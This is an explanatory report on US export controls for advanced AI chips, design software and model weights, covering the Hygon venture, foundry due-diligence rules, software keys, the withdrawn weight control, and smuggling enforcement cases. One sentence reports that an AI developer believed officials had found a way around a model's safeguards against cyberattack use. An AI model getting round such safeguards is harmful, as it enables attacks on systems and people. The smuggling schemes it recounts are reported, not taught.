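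Foreign technology that contains little American technology can fall outside the controls, under the same percentage limits as goods. A company that relies on this allowance must first file a one-time report with BIS, which is not required for goods. Know-how has no obvious market price, so whether the technology is within the limit depends heavily on how the company values its own share.

Very few chip designs are wholly foreign, because most designers use American design software and the foreign direct product rule can bring their work under the EAR. Since October 2022 BIS has used the rule to require a licence when a Chinese company sends certain production designs for 3A090 chips from China to a foreign factory. The design counts as a product of the software even if the Chinese engineers came up with everything in it themselves.

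### What Americans may not do to help

BIS also restricts what "US persons" do, even when the items are not subject to the EAR. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees wherever they are, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A separately incorporated subsidiary in Singapore is not a US person, but its American employees are.

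Under section 744.6, a US person needs a licence to ship, transfer or service items that will help develop or produce chips at an advanced factory in China. A factory counts as advanced if, for example, it makes logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. The rule also covers helping others do this, such as by approving a shipment of Japanese machines. Days after BIS announced the rule in October 2022, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

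The rule focuses on factories, so it covers chip design much less well. An American citizen who works in a Shanghai design office, uses no American technology and has nothing to do with a factory may not need a licence. The limits on US persons are much wider if the design is for weapons or military intelligence. BIS later exempted employees of companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, so an American working for ASML has more freedom than one working for a Chinese toolmaker.

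### AMD's joint venture

In April 2016 AMD announced a joint venture to make server processors with THATIC, an investment company in Tianjin with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AMD was losing money and had a tiny share of the server market. It would receive $293 million in licence fees, followed by royalties, for its designs.

The partners set up two companies in Chengdu. AMD owned 51 per cent of the first, HMC, and THATIC owned 70 per cent of the second, Hygon. AMD licensed its technology to HMC, which licensed it to Hygon. Hygon adapted the design. HMC had a factory make the chips and sold them to Hygon, which sold them in China. The two-company structure probably had to do with AMD's rights to the x86 instruction set, which it shares with Intel under an agreement that limits transfers to companies AMD does not control.

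The technology included AMD's new Zen core. When AnandTech, a hardware review site, tested one of Hygon's processors in 2020, it found the chip almost identical to AMD's own. Hygon had replaced the encryption functions with Chinese ones, and some floating-point instructions ran more slowly. AMD may have reduced performance to stay below the export thresholds for processor cores, but it has not published the technical details that would confirm this.

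The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2019 that Defense Department officials had worried about AMD's deal and wanted the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to review it. AMD replied that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments and other agencies from 2015, and that none had objected. It also said Commerce had told it, before any transfer, that the technology was not restricted. Commerce's answers to such enquiries are confidential. Both accounts may be partly true, since officials can dislike a deal without having a legal ground to object.

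On 21 June 2019 BIS announced that it was adding both Chengdu companies and Sugon, a supercomputer maker closely tied to Hygon, to the Entity List. BIS said Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its computers. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had already said that the licence covered a single generation and that no more would follow.

The listing cut Hygon off from further help, but Hygon kept what AMD had already handed over. It developed later processors, began selling AI accelerators and raised more than 10 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in 2022.

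The AI chip controls would not stop the same deal today. A 32-core processor of that generation running at 3 GHz performs about 1.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second:

TPP = 1.5 × 32 = 48

The lowest threshold in 3A090 is 1,600. AMD would now need a licence to deal with Hygon, which is on the Entity List. With an unlisted partner, whether AMD needed a licence would depend mainly on the older control on processor cores. That control can deter sales. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that the British designer Arm would not sell Alibaba its most powerful server cores because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse licences.

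### Why foreign-investment review does not cover these deals

CFIUS reviews foreign investments in American businesses. THATIC acquired no part of AMD, so the committee had no clear power over the deal. The first draft of a reform bill, in November 2017, would have let CFIUS review arrangements in which a US company with critical technology gave a foreign partner both intellectual property and support in using it, except in ordinary dealings with customers.

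IBM and other companies objected that CFIUS would have to review thousands of routine business deals. They also argued that export controls were the better tool, because the risk comes from the technology and is the same whether a Chinese company gets it through a joint venture or a sale. Congress largely accepted this in 2018. It dropped the provision and passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the same defence law. The act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed control, but BIS was slow to do so. In 2021 staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said the Commerce Department had failed to do this.

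The companies were right that a rule based on technology is harder to avoid by restructuring a deal. But export controls cover only technology already on a list. A CFIUS review of AMD's venture could have considered the partner's connections and the value of teaching a Chinese team to design server processors. By AMD's account, Commerce had only to decide whether the technology was restricted.

Treasury's outbound investment rules have filled part of this gap since 2 January 2025. They apply when a US person invests in a Chinese company, or forms a joint venture with one, that works on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. For chips, the rules divide roughly as follows:

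| Deal with a Chinese partner | Treasury's rule |
|---|---|
| Shares in a company that designs chips at or above the 3A090.a thresholds | Prohibited |
| Joint venture to design such chips | Prohibited |
| Joint venture to design less powerful chips | Notification, unless another prohibition applies |
| Investment in a chip company on the Entity List | Prohibited |
| Plain technology licence for a fee, with no shares or joint venture | Generally not covered |

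A new version of AMD's venture with an unlisted partner would probably need only a notification to Treasury, due within 30 days after the deal closes. Treasury would learn of the deal but could not use the filing to stop it beforehand, whereas BIS can use a notification for a gaming card to stop the export.

Treasury said in 2023 that it did not intend to cover intellectual property licences. If AMD had sold the same designs to THATIC for cash and taken no shares, it would have had nothing to file with Treasury. The exclusion is defensible if the aim is to control the money, contacts and management help that come with an investment, since BIS already controls technology. But a licence for technology just below BIS's thresholds may require no filing with either agency.

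Congress put the outbound programme into law in December 2025 and gave Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations.

### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

Once a company has a design, it needs a chip factory, or foundry, to make it, and few foundries can make advanced chips. BIS therefore uses foundries as a second check on know-how that has already spread.

The case that led to this check came to light in October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. Huawei had not been able to buy lawfully from TSMC since 2020. The House Select Committee on China (2026) says in a letter to BIS that the dies came through Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as if for its own products. According to the letter, TSMC made about $500 million of wafers for Sophgo, and Huawei obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024.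 The committee calls Sophgo a front company, but Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. In August 2026 TSMC still faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

A foundry has difficulty detecting such a scheme. BIS explained in January 2025 that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design, and that the design file might not reveal the finished chip's performance. Another company may also package the dies, and two dies that are each below the threshold can exceed it when joined.

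In earlier guidance, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds, so a dishonest customer could avoid suspicion by ordering a chip just under the 50 billion mark.

### Presuming that a chip is controlled

Since the January 2025 rule, foundries and packagers have had to presume that any logic chip made with a process at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and that its designer meant it for data centres. The presumption covers most modern processors, including those in phones. It mainly affects shipments from a foundry to a designer or packager, because it does not apply to finished computers in 4A090.

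The rule gave foundries and packagers three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and D:5 countries, and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit.
- A packager on BIS's approved list packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, since ordinary chips also gain transistors over time. Nobody has to count them individually:

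Approximate transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × die area

If a process can fit 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as having 20 billion transistors. That is below the limit, but a package with two of these dies exceeds it, at 40 billion. The foundry knows the process and the area, and the packager knows how many dies go into the package, so neither has to trust the designer. The formula overstates the count for a chip whose circuits are less dense than the process allows.

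### Approved and authorised designers

Approved designers are companies that US agencies have vetted. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Broadcom, MediaTek, Boeing and the payments company Block. A company can apply to join if it designs chips or has credible plans to, but not if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The agencies look at each applicant's compliance record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion.

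Authorised designers have not been through this vetting. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which contain mostly US allies, and must not be based or have an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which it reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry fills in a questionnaire on, for example, whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination, and must resolve any worrying answer before going ahead.

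The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorised status to be temporary. The status was due to become much narrower after 13 April 2026, but the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer keeps the status only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application. A German start-up that applies on 31 December 2026 would lose its authorised status on 29 June 2027 if BIS had not approved it by then, though it might still be able to use the transistor count.

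BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests for its opinion but only 20 more approved designers. If most of those requests are applications for approval, many companies will not be approved quickly, if at all.

### What changed in November 2026

The end of the AI Diffusion Rule nearly undermined the duty to presume that a chip was controlled. The foundry rule created that duty, but the worldwide licence requirement that gave it force came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing. A foundry could have argued that it needed no licence to ship even a presumed 3A090.a chip to a design firm in, say, Japan. The House Select Committee said that, as far as it knew, foundries including TSMC had kept to the rule, but it asked BIS to remove the doubt. It suggested, among other things, a separate worldwide licence requirement in section 744.23.

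BIS adopted that suggestion three months later. According to the National Law Review, section 744.23 now requires a licence to ship an advanced 3A090.a chip to any destination for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

BIS also removed both transistor-count routes for designers that are located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in one of the five newly controlled countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one. Foundries have to check location and parent separately, so a German-owned design firm in Malaysia can lose these routes because of its location. BIS says the change concerns designers in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips, and Morrison Foerster also ties it to the designer's location or parent, although Steptoe's summary suggests that every designer must now be approved or authorised.

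| Designer not on the approved list | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| German start-up | Authorised status or transistor count | The same, with tighter authorised status after 31 December |
| Singapore start-up | Transistor count | Needs approval |
| Chinese phone-chip designer | Transistor count | No route, because it cannot be approved or authorised |

Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers without approval, who cannot be authorised because Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5.

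The change goes well beyond AI chips. Xiaomi says its XRING O1 phone processor, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process, has about 19 billion transistors. Under the old rule, TSMC or an approved packager could confirm that such a chip was below the limit and ship it. Now they apparently must treat it as a data centre AI chip, although everyone involved knows it goes into phones. Unless BIS grants licences for such products, Chinese designers will have to use factories in China, whose processes are less advanced.

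The case for going this far is that a low transistor count is weak evidence of how a buyer will use the chip. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the scheme that BIS wanted to stop. A Chinese investor sets up a company in South-East Asia, which divides a large design into smaller chips and orders them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. But a local start-up with no Chinese connection also loses this route and has to wait for approval.

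Foundries and packagers will lose some business too. According to 이, small design firms without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count routes. Six of the 24 packagers on BIS's list are Korean, including Samsung and Doosan Tesna, and being listed is worth less to them now that fewer customers can benefit from it.

A design-services contract can still make the check uncertain. Reuters reported in June 2024 that Broadcom was helping ByteDance develop a 5-nanometre AI chip that would comply with US export rules and be made by TSMC. Broadcom is an approved designer, and ByteDance cannot become one. TSMC can set the presumption aside if Broadcom counts as the designer, but needs a licence if ByteDance does. The five definitions that BIS added to the EAR with the foundry rule do not include "designer". If the chip actually exceeded the 3A090 thresholds, the headquarters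 test would require a licence whoever had designed it, but TSMC would be relying on Broadcom to report the performance correctly.

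## Testing a transfer of software or model weights

An exporter has to classify software separately from the chips it comes with. Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS treats sending a program abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export.

Most software that runs on AI chips can go to most customers without a licence. Programs for designing or making the chips are more restricted, and the rules are poorly suited to trained models.

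### Programs for developing or producing AI chips

Engineers write some programs for one particular chip, such as a simulator that predicts how a new processor will behave or a program that tests finished processors in the factory. If BIS controls the chip, it usually controls these programs too:

| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3D001 | Software specially designed to develop or produce 3A090 chips |
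| 4D090 | Software specially designed or modified to develop or produce 4A090 computers |
| 4D001 | The same for certain computers with AI chips in other entries, such as 4A003.z |
| 5D002.z and 5D992.z | Encryption software that also meets the terms of 3D001 or 4D001 |

Under the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, an encryption program of the kind in the last row gets a ".z" code only if it is also software for developing or producing controlled chips or computers. Running on an H200 does not by itself qualify a program for that code.

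These programs need a licence for broadly the same destinations as the chips. Morrison Foerster confirms that the November 2026 requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil extends to related software. BIS presumes it will refuse software licences for China, because its policy of case-by-case review covers only hardware.

The term "specially designed" is difficult to apply. A program normally meets the definition if its properties are peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. It is excluded if its developer wrote it for both controlled and uncontrolled products and has documents from the time that show this. Nvidia would need a licence to send Shanghai a simulator it wrote for the B200 alone, but not to send the text editor its engineers used to write the simulator.

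### Chip-design tools

Modern processors are too complex to design by hand, so engineers describe what a chip should do in code, and commercial design tools turn that description into a layout of billions of transistors. Three companies dominate the market for these tools: Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, and Siemens EDA, the largely American design-software business of the German group Siemens.

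Their tools can be used to design a washing machine controller as well as an AI chip, so they generally fall outside 3D001, but BIS controls some of them separately. Since October 2022, 3D006 has covered certain tools for chips with gate-all-around transistors, which manufacturers began to adopt at around 3 nanometres. In December 2024, BIS added controls on more software that can be used to design advanced chips.

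The transistor test in 3D006 leaves a large gap. Nvidia's H200 and B200 use an older transistor structure, so 3D006 does not cover tools that can handle only chips like these. Many such tools fall under 3D991, which by itself requires a licence for only a few heavily sanctioned destinations. A Chinese company can therefore buy a tool good enough to design an H200-class chip, though it may struggle to find a factory that will make the chip. The exporter still needs a licence if it knows the tool is for an advanced chip factory in China.

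BIS closed this gap for about six weeks in 2025. According to Cadence's securities filing, BIS told the company on 23 May that it needed a licence to supply 3D991 design software and related technology if any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. Synopsys and Siemens received similar demands, and all three companies restricted Chinese customers' access. China had provided about 16 per cent of Synopsys's revenue in its previous financial year and about 12 per cent of Cadence's.

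BIS withdrew the demands at the start of July, after trade talks in which China agreed to ease its limits on rare earth exports. The timing suggests that the restrictions were at least partly a bargaining tool. They also gave Chinese chip designers a good reason to try Chinese tools, even after the American ones became available again.

### Programming software

An AI chip is hard to use without supporting software. Developers need drivers, compilers that translate their code into the chip's instructions, and libraries of ready-made routines for tasks such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia supplies these in a package called CUDA.

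CUDA helps people use Nvidia's chips, while 3D001 and 4D090 cover software for developing or producing chips and computers. Exporters usually classify programming software like CUDA as 5D992.c or EAR99. 5D992.c typically applies if the software includes encryption and is sold to the general public, and it requires a licence for very few destinations. EAR99 covers everything that is subject to the EAR but not described by any entry on the control list. Nvidia can therefore supply CUDA to an ordinary company in Shanghai without a licence, though the same company would need BIS's approval to receive an H200.

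The customer and the use can still create a licence requirement. Many Entity List entries, including Huawei's, cover all items subject to the EAR, and so cover EAR99 software. Another rule requires a licence for any item that the exporter knows is for running or maintaining a supercomputer in China. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. At Nvidia's advertised peak of 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, about 1,500 H200s would be enough:

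100,000 trillion ÷ 67 trillion = 1,493 chips

A supplier that knowingly provides drivers for a cluster of that size in China may need a licence, even though it could send the same software to a smaller customer without one.

BIS could control programming software more widely by adding the word "use" to its entries. The change would make smuggled chips harder to maintain, but copies of existing versions are already on machines across China. The change would also push Chinese developers towards Huawei's software, an outcome that supporters of H200 sales want to avoid. In October 2025 President Trump threatened export controls on "any and all critical software" for China, but dropped the plan after a trade truce.

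### Software keys

Companies often install software once and then pay for a key, a code that unlocks it for a year or two. Exporters could disagree about how to classify the key, since it is only a short string of characters. BIS settled the question in December 2024 by adding a paragraph to section 734.19:

- A key that unlocks software has the same classification as the software.
- A key that unlocks hardware has the classification of the corresponding software. A key for 5A992 hardware, for example, is 5D992.
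- A key that renews an existing licence follows the same rules.

The rule on renewals matters most for design tools, which BIS gave as an example. Suppose a company in Shanghai lawfully installed a design tool in 2021, and BIS began to control that tool in 2022. The supplier now needs an export licence to send the company its next annual key, and the tool stops working without it. BIS can therefore stop the use of some software years after it left the United States, which it cannot do with a chip that works without a key.

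BIS has traditionally held that a supplier exports nothing if the user receives no code, which may be the case when a Chinese engineer uses a design tool through a web browser. But if the supplier sends a key to unlock a copy in Shanghai, it has made an export.

### Published code and weights

BIS excludes most published information and software from the EAR. Under section 734.7, information or software is published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a library or an open website. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to make firearms.

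The exclusion covers PyTorch, a free toolkit that many developers use to build and train models, because anyone may download its code and pass it on. CUDA is also free to download, but Nvidia limits how people may redistribute it, so it may not count as published. An American company would need a licence to send CUDA to Huawei, but Huawei can download PyTorch like anyone else.

Developers can publish model weights in the same way. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's help. Weights that a company posts on an open website for anyone to copy are outside the EAR. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and redistribute the work. Some developers call a model open but make users fill in a form or forbid them to pass the weights on, and BIS could argue that such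 weights are not published.

The exclusion for published model weights doesn't cover unpublished changes to them. If an American company downloads an open model, trains it further on its own records and doesn't publish the result, the exclusion doesn't apply to the new weights.

### The control on closed weights, 2025 to 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* explains that "closed-weight" meant the developer had not published the weights. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the control left out open-weight models and closed models below that threshold.

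A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. An H200 running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 400 trillion operations per second, so reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours. A company with 10,000 H200s would need almost ten months.

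According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, exporting controlled weights required a licence for every destination, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse outside a short list of allied countries. The control also covered weights produced abroad on facilities built around American AI chips, but it did not stop foreigners from using a model over the internet. BIS said this access would let the world benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

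The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies in the United States that they could have "aided and abetted" a violation if they helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer headquartered outside the favoured countries and the customer then sent the weights home without a licence. It told such companies to ask about the customer's plans and either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

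BIS never enforced the control and removed 4E091 in November 2026.

### What restricts closed weights now

No ECCN now specifically covers model weights, so an American developer can apparently send the weights of its best closed model to an ordinary company in Shanghai without a BIS licence. It needs one for the eight H200s that might run the model. The main restrictions that remain are:

- **Customer.** An Entity List entry that covers all items subject to the EAR covers unpublished weights too.
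- **Use.** The developer may not knowingly supply weights for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or military intelligence in certain countries, including China.
- **Destination.** Embargoes, some of them run by the Treasury, restrict transfers to countries such as Iran, Cuba and North Korea.
- **Chip licences.** The January 2026 rule limits what Chinese cloud companies may do with weights trained on chips they bought under its terms.
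- **Private letters.** BIS can tell a developer that it needs a licence for a particular model.

A model could also contain controlled technology. Nvidia has trained an internal model, ChipNeMo, partly on its own design documents. If a recipient could get such a model to reproduce unpublished methods for a 3A090 chip, sending the weights might also export those methods.

The power to send private letters matters most, because the Commerce Department has already used it on AI models. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any export of its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic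 believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and called the order disproportionate.

The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

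The letter relied on two powers, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies under the 2018 Act. The other lets BIS require a licence if an item might go to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither power depends on 4E091, so removing that entry did not end the power to send another letter.

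These powers apply much less clearly to online access than to weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* notes that the weights of such models typically stay on American servers, and only access crosses the border. To control access by a foreigner in the United States, the government would have to show that using a model "releases" its technology. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that BIS's own rules suggest it does not, except perhaps for employees who work directly with the weights. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

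A developer that sends a copy of the weights abroad has a weaker defence, because the copy has clearly left the country. The developer could still argue that weights are neither software nor "technology". Mondaq notes that the letter did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. BIS could reply that a model's weights are needed to use it, because it cannot run without them.

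Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS could publish a temporary control under 0Y521, a holding category for items it wants to restrict before it has written a permanent entry. Developers would then know in advance which abilities or technical measures lead to a licence requirement, instead of having to guess, as they do after the June letter.

### Should BIS control weights?

The best argument for a control is that weights carry the result of all the computing power used to train them, which for a leading American model is tens of millions of chip-hours. A Chinese company that obtained such a model's weights would not need large numbers of advanced chips for training. A trillion weights of one byte each would fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. The company could run a model of that size on a single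 server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 gigabytes of memory.

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that model weights are harder to replace than the code around them, because developers often publish a model's basic design or others can work it out. It was also concerned that advanced models could help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks.

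Weights are also easy to copy, which weakens the case for the control. A licence requirement alone would not prevent theft, and BIS could not get the weights back once they were stolen. Developers already have strong commercial reasons not to give their best weights away, so the requirement would mostly affect lawful activity, such as placing a model in a Frankfurt data centre to serve German customers. The 2025 rule partly addressed this by attaching security conditions to storing weights abroad, which might have prevented some thefts.

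Controls on model weights could also hinder research. The 2025 control exempted open weights, but outside researchers may need a closed model's weights to study how it works internally. A university in India might have waited months for permission to examine a model for dangerous behaviour. A broader control that covered open weights would do far more damage, since researchers everywhere build on published models. Oddly, under the exemption, a developer would have needed a licence to send closed weights to one hospital in Kenya, but could have posted them online for everyone, including the Chinese military, without one.

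Strong Chinese open models reduce what a US control could achieve. American government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal overall to a US model released about six months earlier, according to Mondaq. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights. If a Chinese company can download a free model that is six months behind, withholding American weights from that company protects a lead of about six months. That lead is a weak reason to control a model that mainly improves routine writing, but it could still be valuable for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders would have time to fix them first.

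The case for a control is therefore strongest if it covers only a few models with dangerous abilities and is combined with rules on how securely developers store them. A threshold based on training operations is easy to write into a rule, but it is a crude way to identify those models. A model can be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and have no special skill in cyberattacks, and better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

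### A bundled deal

Suppose an American company offers an insurer in Shanghai a complete claims-handling system. The insurer has no links to the military and is not on the Entity List, and BIS has sent no private letter about any part of the system.

| Part of the deal | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eight servers with 64 H200s | Yes, with case-by-case review if the seller meets the January 2026 conditions | AI chips for China |
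| CUDA and drivers | No | Software for using chips |
| PyTorch | No | Published |
| Annual key for server management software in 5D992.c | No | Same classification as the software |
| Factory test program, specially designed for the server boards, so that a local firm can make spares | Yes, and BIS presumes refusal | 4D090 software |
| Two-week course on operating the servers | No | Operation alone does not meet the definition of "use" |
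| Weights of a closed American model | No | No ECCN covers weights |

The seller should leave the test program out of the deal or apply for it separately, since BIS could approve the servers and refuse the program. If BIS refused the servers, the seller could still supply the model, and the insurer could run it on chips it already had.

If the insurer is on the Entity List and its entry covers all items subject to the EAR, the seller needs a licence for every part except PyTorch and any training based only on published material.

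The seller also has to know how the chips arrived, because General Prohibition Ten, a catch-all rule in the EAR, bars anyone from knowingly servicing or otherwise dealing with an illegally exported item. If the insurer had bought smuggled H200s and the American company knew it, installing CUDA on them could be a violation, even though CUDA needs no licence.

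## Finding chips that were diverted and enforcing the rules

A buyer who plans to divert chips can lie on a licence application, a notification or a customer questionnaire. BIS therefore has to find out whether the chips reached the declared customer and were put to the declared use. It often learns this only after delivery, too late to stop the shipment.

### How BIS learns of a diversion

BIS analysts can start with export filings, in which exporters report a product's classification, value and recipient before the goods leave the United States. The analysts look for oddities, such as a new trading company that buys thousands of servers. But a Taiwanese factory that ships servers directly to Malaysia makes no US filing, so BIS depends on foreign customs data or the supplier's own records for those shipments.

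Exporters must keep records for five years and show them to BIS on request. When BIS investigated Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company it later put on the Entity List, it asked Nvidia for records of both direct and indirect sales. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns resellers that the government may review their deals through a supplier's files before contacting them.

BIS can also send officials to carry out pre-licence checks, before it decides on an application, and post-shipment verifications, to establish whether goods are where they should be. Both need the host government's cooperation. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to restrict a company if its government blocks a check for 60 days. This gives the Chinese government a reason to allow checks, but inspectors still cannot arrive unannounced.

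Offering lighter penalties can persuade established firms to report their own mistakes, but smugglers have no reason to confess. To catch deliberate diversion, BIS needs tips from employees, competitors and banks, or help from intelligence agencies, which may identify a suspect long before prosecutors have evidence they can use in court.

In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants for tips. An informant whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Because the reward depends on the fines collected, it could be very large if the violator is a big company, or nothing if the violator is a shell company with no money.

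### Staff, checks and the volume of trade

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By its budget request for the 2027 financial year, it had 25 and wanted more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

In the 2025 financial year, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* says officers abroad carried out about 88 per cent of them. That is about 135 checks for each of the 12 officers.

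Those checks covered every kind of product BIS controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals. At an assumed $60,000 per chip, Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026 would alone represent over 1.9 million chips. Many of those chips stayed in the United States, and one visit can cover thousands in a single data centre, but BIS can clearly inspect only a small fraction of the sites abroad.

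Congress increased BIS's funding to $235 million for 2026, less than the $303 million the administration requested. For 2027, the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. His request would raise enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement staff, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

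More money may not be enough if BIS does not plan how to use it. The Government Accountability Office found that the agency had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). BIS officials blamed unpredictable budgets.

### Penalties

The 2018 Act and related laws provide several penalties:

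- **Prison and criminal fines.** A person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Prosecutors can also bring a smuggling charge, which carries up to 10 years.
- **Civil fines.** BIS can impose about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It does not have to prove intent.
- **Denial orders.** BIS can bar a person or company from taking part in exports that are subject to the EAR.
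- **Seizure and forfeiture.** The government can take the chips and the proceeds.

A fine of twice the transaction's value may not deter a smuggler who is unlikely to be caught. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 50 per cent of a shipment's value if undetected and pays the maximum civil fine if caught. The seller still profits on average if the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent. The threat of prison adds a deterrent for individuals who live where US authorities can arrest them.

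Total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a few large cases account for much of the increase. BIS fined Cadence, a chip-design software company, $95 million in July 2025 for supplying Chinese companies on the Entity List. That was 88 per cent of the $108 million in civil penalties BIS imposed that financial year. In the first six and a half months of the next financial year, BIS imposed just over $258 million, including $252 million in a settlement with Applied Materials, a chipmaking-equipment company. Neither case was about AI chips, so although the totals show that BIS is willing to punish large American companies, they are a poor measure of how well it catches chip smugglers.

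The government normally has five years to bring a case. In February 2026, David Peters, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, asked Congress to extend this to ten. The change would help with complicated schemes that are discovered late, although the chips would be obsolete by then.

### Two smuggling cases and a settlement

In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers.

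A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others, but not the company itself. According to the indictment, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for Chinese customers, and at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the group showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already left. If that is true, inspectors who only count machines can be fooled.

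In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million to settle a civil case in which BIS accused it of sending chipmaking equipment worth about $126 million through South Korea to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List, without the necessary licences. The penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the most BIS could impose under that formula. A large listed company can afford such a penalty and has a strong reason to settle so that it can keep exporting, but a smuggling network can close one company and open another.

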